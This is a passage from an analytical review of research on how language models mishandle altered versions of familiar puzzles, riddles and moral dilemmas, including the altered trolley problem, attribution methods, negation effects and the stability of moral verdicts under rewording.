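Suppose that replacing both occurrences of "trolley" raises the score by 1, and that also replacing "pulling" and "lever" raises it by another 5. The failure rate would be 81% after the first change and 3% after both. If the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, the first change would have no visible effect. But the four words don't interact in this example, because their effects on the score just add up. So the replacement results, as reported, don't confirm that the words act jointly.

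**Smaller groups of words can offset the four-word effect.** Suppose that replacing a word with a synonym had exactly the same effect as masking it, and that the score is +3.5 with none of the four original words. "Pulling", "lever" and their interaction contribute −5 in total. All four words together have an AND interaction of −4, and the smaller groups that include "trolley" contribute +3 in total. The full prompt then scores 3.5 − 5 − 4 + 3 = −2.5, which means 92% wrong answers. Replacing "trolley" removes both the −4 and the +3, which leaves −1.5, or 82% wrong answers. So replacing "trolley" can have a weak effect despite a strong negative interaction, but only if the other terms happen to offset most of that interaction.

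**SPEX mostly tested prompts with many missing words.** Its masks hide about half of the story on average, whereas the replacement test used the whole story. With so much hidden, the model may need "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" together to produce the familiar answer. In the complete prompt, it also has "runaway", "five people" and "tied to the track" as clues to the classic problem, so losing one word matters less. Words that act jointly in the masked prompts could therefore look redundant in the full text.

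This last explanation seems the most plausible because it doesn't require effects to cancel. If each word is kept half the time, only a quarter of the masked prompts contain both "away" and "from". Many of the others don't indicate that the five people are safe, so "False" may be a reasonable answer to them. Under this explanation, the four-word interaction could describe how the model responds to trolley problems in general. To explain the error, we would also need to explain why "away" had so little influence when it was visible.

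Running SPEX on the same story with "toward" in place of "away from" would help show whether the interaction is specific to the mistake. If the same interaction appeared at the same strength, it would be a general response to the trolley problem, as Kang and colleagues suspect. The smaller check described earlier, masking the four words in all 16 combinations within the otherwise complete prompt, would show directly whether the error needs all four.

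### Llama makes the same mistake in a different way

Kang and colleagues gave the same problem to Llama 3.2 3B, the small open model from their question-answering tests. It answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs, close to GPT-4o mini's 7.9%, but the two models' attributions differed.

For Llama, SHAP gave the most negative scores to later words such as "pulling" and "lever", while the words around them had positive scores. SPEX found that many words in the last sentence individually pushed toward the wrong answer. It also found a third-order interaction among the words "you haven't yet" and a strong negative interaction between "trolley" and the first word, "A".

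The prompt's last sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, so it should make "True" more likely. Kang and colleagues deleted it to check, and Llama's accuracy rose to 20.8%. They don't say how many times they ran the shortened prompt. If they also ran it 1,000 times, the 9-point improvement has a margin of error of about 3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The deletion supports the attribution for the sentence as a whole, but it doesn't confirm the interactions, because removing 15 words at once can't show which of them mattered or whether they acted together. Most of the error also remained. In log-odds, accuracy rose from −2.01 to −1.34, about a third of the way to an even split.

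No one seems to have reported the same deletion for GPT-4o mini, where it would be more informative. SHAP suggests that the last sentence helps that model, so deleting it should make the answers worse. But deleting it would also remove "pulling" and break up the four-word group, which should make the answers better. The result would show which effect is stronger in the complete prompt.

The two models may fail for different reasons, as their different attributions suggest, but they may also share a cause. Both received the same unusual statement with "not" in it. The researchers never masked that statement, so neither SHAP nor SPEX could detect its effect.

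### Could the word "not" have caused the error?

A model can answer "False" for two reasons. It may give the classic verdict that you should pull the lever, and therefore reject the statement that you should not. Or it may interpret the story correctly but miss the "not" in the statement. In that case, "False" is the wrong answer to the statement but the correct verdict on pulling the lever.

| Verdict on the story | Answer if "not" has its normal effect | Answer if "not" has no effect |
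|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | False (wrong) | True (right by accident) |
| Leave the lever alone | True (right) | False (wrong) |

A third possibility is that the model prefers the word "False" regardless of the story. The 92.1% figure can't distinguish between these explanations.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested the same version of GPT-4o mini on the classic trolley problem. The model answered "Yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" in all 100 runs. Himmelreich then asked whether one should *not* pull the lever, with the possible answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". The model still answered "Yes" 91% of the time, which reversed its verdict. Two OpenAI models that reason before answering handled the change much better. The smaller model, o3-mini, switched to "No" every time, while o3 did so 89% of the time and mostly refused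 to answer in the remaining runs.

So GPT-4o mini's one-word answers to negated questions are not a reliable guide to its verdict. However, the preference for "Yes" in Himmelreich's test does not explain the wrong answer to the altered trolley problem. If it carries over to "True", it should have produced the right answer. The order of the options should have helped too, because "True" came first, and Himmelreich found that putting "No" before "Yes" lowered the share of "Yes" answers from 100% to 88%. Still, "Yes" and "True" are different words in different kinds of question, so the preference may not carry over.

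The attributions also suggest that "not" had its normal effect on GPT-4o mini. According to SHAP, the warning about strain pushed the model toward "True". That makes sense if the warning counts against pulling the lever and the model takes "not" into account. If the model had ignored "not", the warning should have pushed it toward "False".

In Llama, the warning pushed toward "False", a result Kang and colleagues call counterintuitive. It would be explained if "not" had little effect. But the warning also contains the familiar phrase "pulling the lever", so deleting the warning might have helped only by making the story less like the classic one.

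Other evidence on small models makes the negation explanation for Llama more credible. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with statements such as "They should X" and "They should not X". Four small open models, including one from the Llama 3.2 family, rejected 76% of the positive statements and 77% of the negative ones. On average, adding "not" made almost no difference to how often they disagreed.

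A model with that habit would usually answer "False" to "You should not pull the lever", whatever the story. The average of 77% isn't far below Llama's 88.2% on the altered trolley problem, so much of Llama's error may come from this habit rather than from the trolley story.

Elkins and Chun (2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model separately in a related audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. The model's rate of support for an action varied by 50 to 100 percentage points between framings, depending on the subject area. Some framings changed more than the word "not", so this is weaker evidence about negation. Forced choices may also exaggerate the problem. When people coded a sample of responses from the study of 16 models, Elkins and Chun found that the agree-or-disagree format had overcounted genuine support for an action by 38%.

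"False" is also defensible if both choices are acceptable, because rejecting "You should not pull the lever" doesn't strictly mean that you should pull it. A model could regard pulling the lever as pointless but harmless. This reading is probably rare, since only 1 of the 198 responses that people coded for Elkins and Chun explicitly judged an action to be permissible. It also fits this story badly, because reversing the trolley could endanger five people.

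The replacement test is evidence that negation doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's error. The model answered the new prompt correctly almost every time, so if that prompt still asked what "you should not" do, the model could handle the negation when the wording was less familiar. Familiar words and "not" might still have caused the error together, but SPEX couldn't have detected that interaction because "not" was never masked.

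### Tests that would separate the explanations

A few simple changes to the prompt would show whether the model answered as if this were the familiar story, missed the "not", or tends to answer "False" in general. The table shows the answer we would expect if each explanation were the only cause.

| Change to the prompt | Right answer | Familiar story | Missed "not" | Preference for "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
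| Ask about "You should pull the lever" | False | True | False | False |
| Have the trolley head toward the people, with a side track where one person would die | usually False | False | True | False |
| Ask for a choice between "pull" and "leave" | leave | pull | leave | no prediction |
| Use an unfamiliar story in which acting is clearly unwise, and keep "should not" | True | True | False | False |

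Removing "not" is the most useful of these, because only the familiar-story explanation predicts that the model would then answer "True". Using "pull" and "leave" as the answers avoids having to decide what "False" was meant to reject.

Other changes would test for biases caused by the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes three things that a yes-or-no answer combines: the verdict, the answer word and that word's position. A "True" or "False" answer combines the same three. Experimenters can separate them by switching the order of the options and using neutral labels such as A and B, with each label standing for "pull" in half of the runs.

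The replacement test needs its own controls. Ideally, it would use several synonyms for each word and run all 16 combinations with both the original statement and one reworded to match the story. At 100 runs per version, each set of synonyms would take 3,200 runs, less than an eighth of the 27,648 that SPEX needs for a prompt of this length at its usual settings.

All versions of the prompt should also run in the same session. Himmelreich found that the larger GPT-4o answered "Yes" to one trolley question 30.3% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. Butler and colleagues don't say when they ran the replacement test or whether they reran the original prompt alongside it. Drift probably can't explain a change from 92% to near zero, but it could hide a moderate effect from replacing "trolley", which they report had "little impact".

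### One prompt and two models from 2024

The researchers presented the altered trolley problem as a case study. They chose a prompt that the models got wrong, so the 92.1% can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o mini fails on altered dilemmas. A single prompt also can't show whether such failures usually involve groups of four words. To find out, researchers would need many altered stories, and would have to identify the four-word group on some versions of each story and test it on others.

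No one seems to have published a test of this exact prompt on a 2026 model. The o3 results suggest that reasoning before answering helps with negation. But Himmelreich used the classic problem, so those results don't show whether o3 would notice that the trolley is heading away.

The answer format still causes problems in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* covers ten frontier models, 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. It found that biases related to the form of the answer were widespread but varied by model, and that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features. Rerunning the altered trolley problem on a current model would therefore require the same controls as for GPT-4o mini.

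Attribution would also take more runs for a model that reasons before answering, because its final answer can depend on which line of reasoning it happens to produce. The probability of "True" after one line of reasoning therefore isn't a stable score for the prompt. An experimenter could instead run each masked prompt 100 times and use the share of "True" answers. With 2,090 masks, the upper end of ProxySPEX's range, that would take 209,000 runs for this one story. It makes more sense to first check whether a current model gets the problem wrong at all.

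## Do models give the familiar answer when a famous puzzle is changed?

Researchers have altered many well-known puzzles and compared a model's answers to both versions to find out how common errors like the one on the altered trolley problem are. Much of this work builds on the 30 easy questions in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024), 12 of which are logic puzzles. Later studies used more puzzles, and a few added controls that help show why the models fail.

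### Easier puzzles, worse answers

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one just enough to make the answer obvious, calling the results "unpuzzles". In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes a short argument about remainders. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a different yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

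All ten models solved fewer unpuzzles than original puzzles. The table shows six of the models. Its last column counts answers that contain assumptions or reasoning steps carried over from the original puzzle.

| Model | Originals solved | Unpuzzles solved | Unpuzzle answers with leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 of 97 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 of 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 of 97 |
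| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 of 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 of 97 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted |

The drop ranges from 13 points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The paper's text gives 9.1 and 54, which don't match its table.) Malek and colleagues counted leftovers for eight models. About 82% of the wrong answers contained leftovers, calculated from those counts and the accuracy figures. Depending on the model, 14 to 40 of the 97 answers gave a wrong solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

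A correct answer can also contain reasoning left over from the original puzzle. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" but repeated the argument about remainders. That argument shows only that the original puzzle's obstacle is gone, and the response left out the simple solution of pairing up the purple and yellow chameleons.

Leftovers from the original puzzle suggest that it interfered, but the models might instead be bad at these easy questions in general. To check, the researchers gave 64 of the unpuzzles a new setting and kept the logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans, and whenever supporters of two different teams met, both switched to the third team. Average accuracy across nine models was 52% on the unpuzzles and 62% on the rewritten versions. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points.

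This control is the best evidence in these studies that familiar wording causes errors. But familiar wording isn't the only cause, because the models still got 38% of the rewritten versions wrong. The rewriting may also have made some questions clearer, since o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new versions and people checked them. o3's 5-point gain amounts to about three questions.

### Do warnings and worked examples help?

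A model might give the familiar answer because it treats the change as a typo, which would be helpful if the user had really made one. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this explanation with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, most at elementary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

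Accuracy on the altered problems was 52 points lower on average. The July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which also failed the altered trolley problem, solved 61% of the originals and 19% of the altered problems.

Yan and colleagues then added a warning that the problems were correct and that the model should take them literally. This raised accuracy on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, so treating the alterations as typos probably explains little of the gap. The warning could also lower accuracy on the original problems, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which fell from 82% to 44%. With the warning, models often became too strict, for example refusing to judge whether a game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair".

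Worked examples helped somewhat more. For nine of the models, the researchers reported these average gains on altered problems:

| Added to the prompt | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| The original problem and its solution | 5 |
| The original problem, its solution and the warning | 13 |
| One other altered problem and its solution | 4 |
| Five other altered problems and their solutions | 10 |

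The best model, o1, solved only 49% of the altered problems, even when it was shown the original problem beside the altered one and warned to read literally. The 32 altered problems with no solution were the hardest. Without help, none of the nine models recognized more than 15% of them as unsolvable.

The 52-point gap probably overstates the effect of the alterations, because the researchers chose originals that leading models could already solve, which guaranteed high scores on the originals but not on the altered versions. Even without the comparison, the low scores on the altered problems are striking, because a child could solve many of them.

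Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, got similar results from stricter instructions. They made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. The leading models scored almost perfectly on the classics. On the variants, human graders marked 60% of o3's answers correct and 30% of GPT-4o's, with four other commercial models in between. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%. Telling these five not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge raised their scores by 5 to 10 points.

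### Does it help to reason first?

GPT-4o mini had to answer the trolley question in one word, and a model that can reason first might do better. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. Reasoning may explain this gap, but the two models also differ in other ways. A fairer test compares the same model with reasoning on and off.

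Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 80 altered puzzles in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. One was based on the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which each mature pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month. In the altered version the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is never more than one pair. A model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, reinterpreted the condition as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. Another prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated that statement as a typo.

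Yan and colleagues tested two models with reasoning off and with reasoning on. The next table shows the percentage of altered problems that each model solved in each setting.

| Model | Study | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues | 68 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | Jang and colleagues | 65 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues | 73 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues | 66 | 66 |
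| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yan and colleagues | 27 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yan and colleagues | 21 | 24 |

Reasoning made three of the results much worse and had little effect on the other three. The large drops come from a narrow set of 80 puzzles, all variations on ten basic ideas. A model that reasons incorrectly about one idea may fail every puzzle based on that idea.

Jang and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the early part of each response reflected the altered conditions. With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses passed this check, but only 38% of those ended in the right answer. With reasoning off, 84% passed, and 74% of those ended in the right answer. Most of the wrong answers with reasoning on therefore came from responses that had correctly reflected the conditions early on.

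Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its accuracy on altered competition math problems from 30% to 51% but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to return to a familiar solution, but it also provides the steps that hard problems require.

### Riddles without a trick

The most recent of these comparisons, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), tests the same idea with riddles. One asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the lookalike, he leaves on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave every riddle to nine models ten times.

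The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. In 90.8% of the errors on lookalikes, the model looked for a trick that wasn't there. Scores on the lookalikes varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the real riddles (98.8%) and the worst on the lookalikes (30.1%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% on the real riddles and 91.1% on the lookalikes. The other seven models scored between 38% and 62% on the lookalikes. The researchers report that no response used extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

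A hundred people, who each answered six of the riddles, showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the lookalikes right. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people reason more flexibly than the models. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. Someone who knows the joke about the horse might also give it as the answer when the cowboy leaves on Monday. Testing this would require teaching people the original riddles first.

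The researchers measured memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the lookalikes even though both had memorized equally many riddles.

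Fascendini and colleagues say they haven't identified which features of a riddle cause the error. The final question may be one of them. Nine of the lookalikes still include a question about how something is possible, which implies that something is odd. In one, five people each take an egg from a basket of six, and the question is how it's possible that one egg is left. A person might suspect a catch too, even without having heard the original. But this wording can't explain every error, because other lookalikes end with "What am I?" The pairs also differ in how many words the researchers changed, from one word in the cowboy riddle to most of a sentence in others, so the average scores don't show how much any particular word contributes.

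### A case where one word seems to be enough

*When Words Change the Model* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2025) comes closer to identifying a trigger. It studies constraint programming, in which a person writes down the rules that a schedule or layout must satisfy, and a program called a solver searches for a solution. Pellegrino and Mauro asked Claude 4, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate verbal descriptions of 11 classic problems into code for such a solver. Each problem came in its usual form, in a new setting, and in the new setting with a distracting addition.

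In the new setting, Sudoku became a game of placing queens in different garments on a chessboard. All three models still translated it correctly. The researchers then rephrased the goal as placing the queens to "maximise" the number of garments on the board while avoiding attacks. All three models wrote code that searched for a maximum, although any arrangement that followed the rules would have been a solution.

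Pellegrino and Mauro conjecture that the word "maximise" caused this. That is plausible, but they added a whole clause and gave each model only one attempt. The word also didn't always have this effect. In a problem about hanging paintings, the distracting sentence included the goal to "maximise the aesthetic impact". GPT-4 added this goal to its code, while Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 left it out (and got the problem wrong for a different reason). The effect of "maximise" may therefore depend on the words around it, which would make it an interaction after all. Replacing only that word and running each version many times would be a better test.

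Across all 11 problems, the number of correct translations changed like this:

| Version | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual description | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting with distraction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A new setting lowered accuracy on the classic problems but raised it on the unpuzzles. Both results make sense if familiar wording prompts the model to reproduce a remembered solution. That helps on the classic problems, where the remembered solution is correct, and hurts when someone has changed the problem. The link between memorization and riddle scores follows the same pattern.

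### How common is the failure now?

No one seems to have published results on altered puzzles for models from the second half of 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) covers recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it uses 23,777 ordinary human-written puzzles. High scores on those wouldn't show whether a model can handle altered versions, as Claude Opus 4.6's riddle scores demonstrate.

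Extrapolating from older models is risky. In the 2025 studies, newer models usually did better on altered puzzles. But in *The Riddle Riddle*, both the best and the worst scores on lookalikes came from recent flagship models, so a model's release date is a poor guide to how it will do. The failure was still common in several leading models in the first half of 2026, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score shows it was avoidable.

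Rerunning the old tests on current models wouldn't fully settle the question either, because newer models may have seen the altered puzzles during training and memorized those answers too. The unpuzzles are available online, and *The Riddle Riddle* includes all 30 pairs with their answers. A fair test would need newly altered puzzles.

### How matched pairs could identify the trigger

These studies show that the familiar form of a puzzle can override facts stated in the prompt. None of them measures interactions between words. Malek and colleagues came close, because they varied both the logic and the wording. On the 64 puzzles with rewritten versions, the average results were:

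| | Original logic | Altered logic |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 68% | 52% |
| New wording | not tested | 62% |

Without results for the original puzzles in new wording, it is unclear why new wording helped on the altered ones. If it also made the original puzzles 10 points easier, the rewritten versions might just be clearer. If it made them harder or had no effect, familiar wording would hurt performance only on altered puzzles, which would be an interaction between the wording and the change in logic.

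The same calculation works on a model's scores. For the cowboy riddle, the value function can be the log-probability of the familiar answer (the horse is called Sunday) minus that of the literal answer (one night after Sunday is Monday). The scores below are invented, and the neutral wording describes another traveler in language that doesn't resemble the riddle.

| Wording | Leaves on Sunday | Leaves on Monday | Effect of the change |
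|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | +6 | +4 | −2 |
| Neutral | +2 | −6 | −8 |

In neutral wording, changing "Sunday" to "Monday" lowers the score by 8 and makes the literal answer the more likely one. In familiar wording, the same change lowers the score by only 2, and the horse answer is still more likely. The interaction is −2 − (−8) = +6, which measures how much the familiar wording weakens the effect of the new fact.

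The next step would be to find out which familiar words lead the model to the familiar answer. An experimenter could mask or replace the riddle's other words and test each variation with both "Sunday" and "Monday". Masking the day as well would waste runs, because the two versions are identical without it. Groups of words that interact with the day change how much it affects the answer, while other groups have the same effect in both versions.

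The remedy may depend on which words prompt the familiar answer. If "How is this possible?" were mainly responsible, rewording the question would help with many riddles at once. If several clues from one particular riddle were responsible, the remedy would depend on whether the model needs all of them or any one is enough. In the memorization test, models could often reproduce the rest of a riddle from its first 40%, which hints that the clues are redundant, although a model that recalls the text won't necessarily give the old answer.

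The closest existing experiment uses an everyday question, whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to have a car washed. Driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures this error as the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". At 100 meters, six of the seven models tested preferred walking in every phrasing of the question. Masking the distance moved all seven toward driving. Changing the goal of washing the car had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction.

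*The Model Says Walk* also varies the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compares the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it's close. Distance should affect the answer only for the coffee shop, so a model that understood the problem would show a strong interaction between goal and distance. Instead, the car-wash goal lowered each model's score for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance. The effects of goal and distance were mostly additive, and the models went wrong because the interaction was missing.

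In the trolley case, SPEX found a large interaction in a prompt that the model got wrong. On the car-wash question, a similar search for a trigger might find nothing unusual, because an interaction that should be there is missing. To notice this, an experimenter would have to compare the prompt with a matched one, such as the coffee-shop question, and work out in advance which words should depend on each other.

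Matched pairs should also include prompts that the model gets right. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) redefines familiar words within a prompt, for example by saying that "doctor" means "forest". Even when a model follows the new definition, it may give extra probability to a word like "hospital". Accuracy alone would miss this, but a value function based on log-probabilities can detect it.

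The experiment would take a modest number of model runs. The cowboy riddle has 20 words and, with the switch counted as one of the 20 features, would take about 690 runs at the upper end of ProxySPEX's usual range. Thirty riddles of that length would take about 21,000 runs, fewer than SPEX needs for the trolley prompt alone. The experimenter could look for recurring triggers in half of the riddles, then replace those words in the complete text of the other half and see whether the literal answers return.

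## How do changes of wording affect answers to moral dilemmas?

A model can mishandle the wording of a dilemma in two opposite ways. It is unstable if its answer changes when the dilemma is reworded but the facts stay the same, and rigid if its answer stays the same after a small change of wording reverses the facts. The altered trolley problem tests for rigidity by changing a few words so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which removes the reason to pull the lever.

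A test for one of these failures can miss the other. For example, a model that answered "pull the lever" to every trolley story would be perfectly stable but would get every altered version wrong.

### When only the wording changes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests the stability of models' verdicts using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models gave 129,156 verdicts on altered versions of these posts. For each verdict, the model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

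Another model wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three made surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding that the weather was unusually warm. Two retold the story, one in the third person and one in the first person without the forum's slang. The other six added or changed a remark that might sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and judged that all preserved the core conflict.

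The table shows how often the verdict changed, in percent.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks | Identical runs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

The last column gives the noise floor, which is how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run again. They change because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If about 8% of verdicts would change on a rerun, a change of 7.5% after an edit is no evidence that the edit had an effect. The change rates for surface edits fall within the 4% to 13% range seen on reruns, while those for changes in point of view clearly exceed it.

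This comparison slightly favors the models. The noise floor counts posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, whereas a flip means that a single run on the altered post differed from the majority of those three, and three runs have more chances to disagree. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one more run on the original post would differ from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree. The comparable noise is therefore roughly 3% to 6% on average, and 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1, so surface edits probably change a few verdicts. But more than nine in ten verdicts stayed the same after these edits, which is strong evidence against the claim that any rewording changes a moral answer.

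### Why point of view is a harder case

A change in point of view may carry information. A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the verdict, who may have left things out, while a third-person account sounds more neutral. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly change how intentional an act seems or how close the people are, and that these changes can matter morally.

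Differences in the instructions, if there were any, may also explain part of the 24.3%. The paper says in one place that each format had its own evaluation prompt, and in another that the instructions were identical throughout. Formatting changes in multiple-choice prompts can shift answers, and the models here were sensitive to instructions even when the story stayed the same. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. These two percentages are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The 100 posts included equal numbers of four verdicts, so they probably contained more borderline cases than the full collection, where over half the verdicts blamed the other party.

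When the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge it, 55% of the verdicts changed. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and many responses gave practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free-form responses into verdicts. Two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the changes are probably sorting errors.

Verdicts flipped most often where the original verdict was uncertain. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice of a caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. The new ending was meant to make him look better, but it also makes him sound less willing to listen, so a person might have changed their mind too.

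Some large swings in other studies are also smaller than they look. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o answered "Yes" 14% of the time when the prompt only mentioned the trolley problem by name, and 100% of the time when the prompt described the situation. But only 17% of the answers to the shorter prompt were "No", and the other 69% were refusals or took no clear side, so the wording mostly affected whether the model took a clear side.

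In the footbridge version of the dilemma, stopping the trolley requires pushing a person off a bridge. GPT-4o mini said "Yes" to "Should I push?" 7% of the time, but said that pushing was morally permissible 92% of the time. The gap could be instability, but the two questions differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

### When a few words change the facts

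In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for rigidity. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies and changed a word or two in each, sometimes only a letter, so that the meaning changed but most of the text did not. They collected ratings from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical) from 374 people in the United States, each of whom saw either the original or the reworded scenarios. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model further trained on human responses from psychology experiments.

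The next table gives average ratings for four of the scenarios, before and after the change.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.5 → +1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
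| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average rating crossed the neutral point eight times, while GPT-4o mini's never did. The instructions included a warning that some scenarios would seem strange and that this was not a mistake, so the model had little reason to treat "shave" as a typo for "shame".

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between original and reworded | Average change in rating |
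|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

People considered every original scenario clearly good or clearly bad, so a rater who only sorted them into those two groups would also reach a correlation of about 0.99. This makes the near-perfect correlations on those scenarios less impressive. The reworded scenarios are a harder test because many of them fall between clearly good and clearly bad.

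The evidence of rigidity is strongest for the two GPT models. For Llama and CENTAUR, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was higher than for people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both models did respond to the rewording differently from people in a separate comparison of regression lines.

Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. People gave an average of +1.8 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that some read "into" as "across". Other changes produced odd scenarios with no obviously right rating, such as an offer to help a neighbor paint his dog. The study shows that a model can match human ratings on familiar scenarios and still be rigid, but all four models are now old, so it doesn't show how common this is in current models.

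### When the context changes

Many changes to a dilemma neither leave the facts alone nor reverse them. They add a consideration that might reasonably shift the answer, but no one can say by exactly how much. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied three such changes in 302 dilemmas, each of which offers a choice between breaking a moral rule and keeping it. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The variations were:

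- Consequentialist: killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- Emotional: a recording contains the hostages' terrified screams.
- Relational: the hostages are "your family".

Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, split across three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options. The changes made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequentialist change had the largest effect, followed by the emotional and then the relational one. Models that were less likely to break the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

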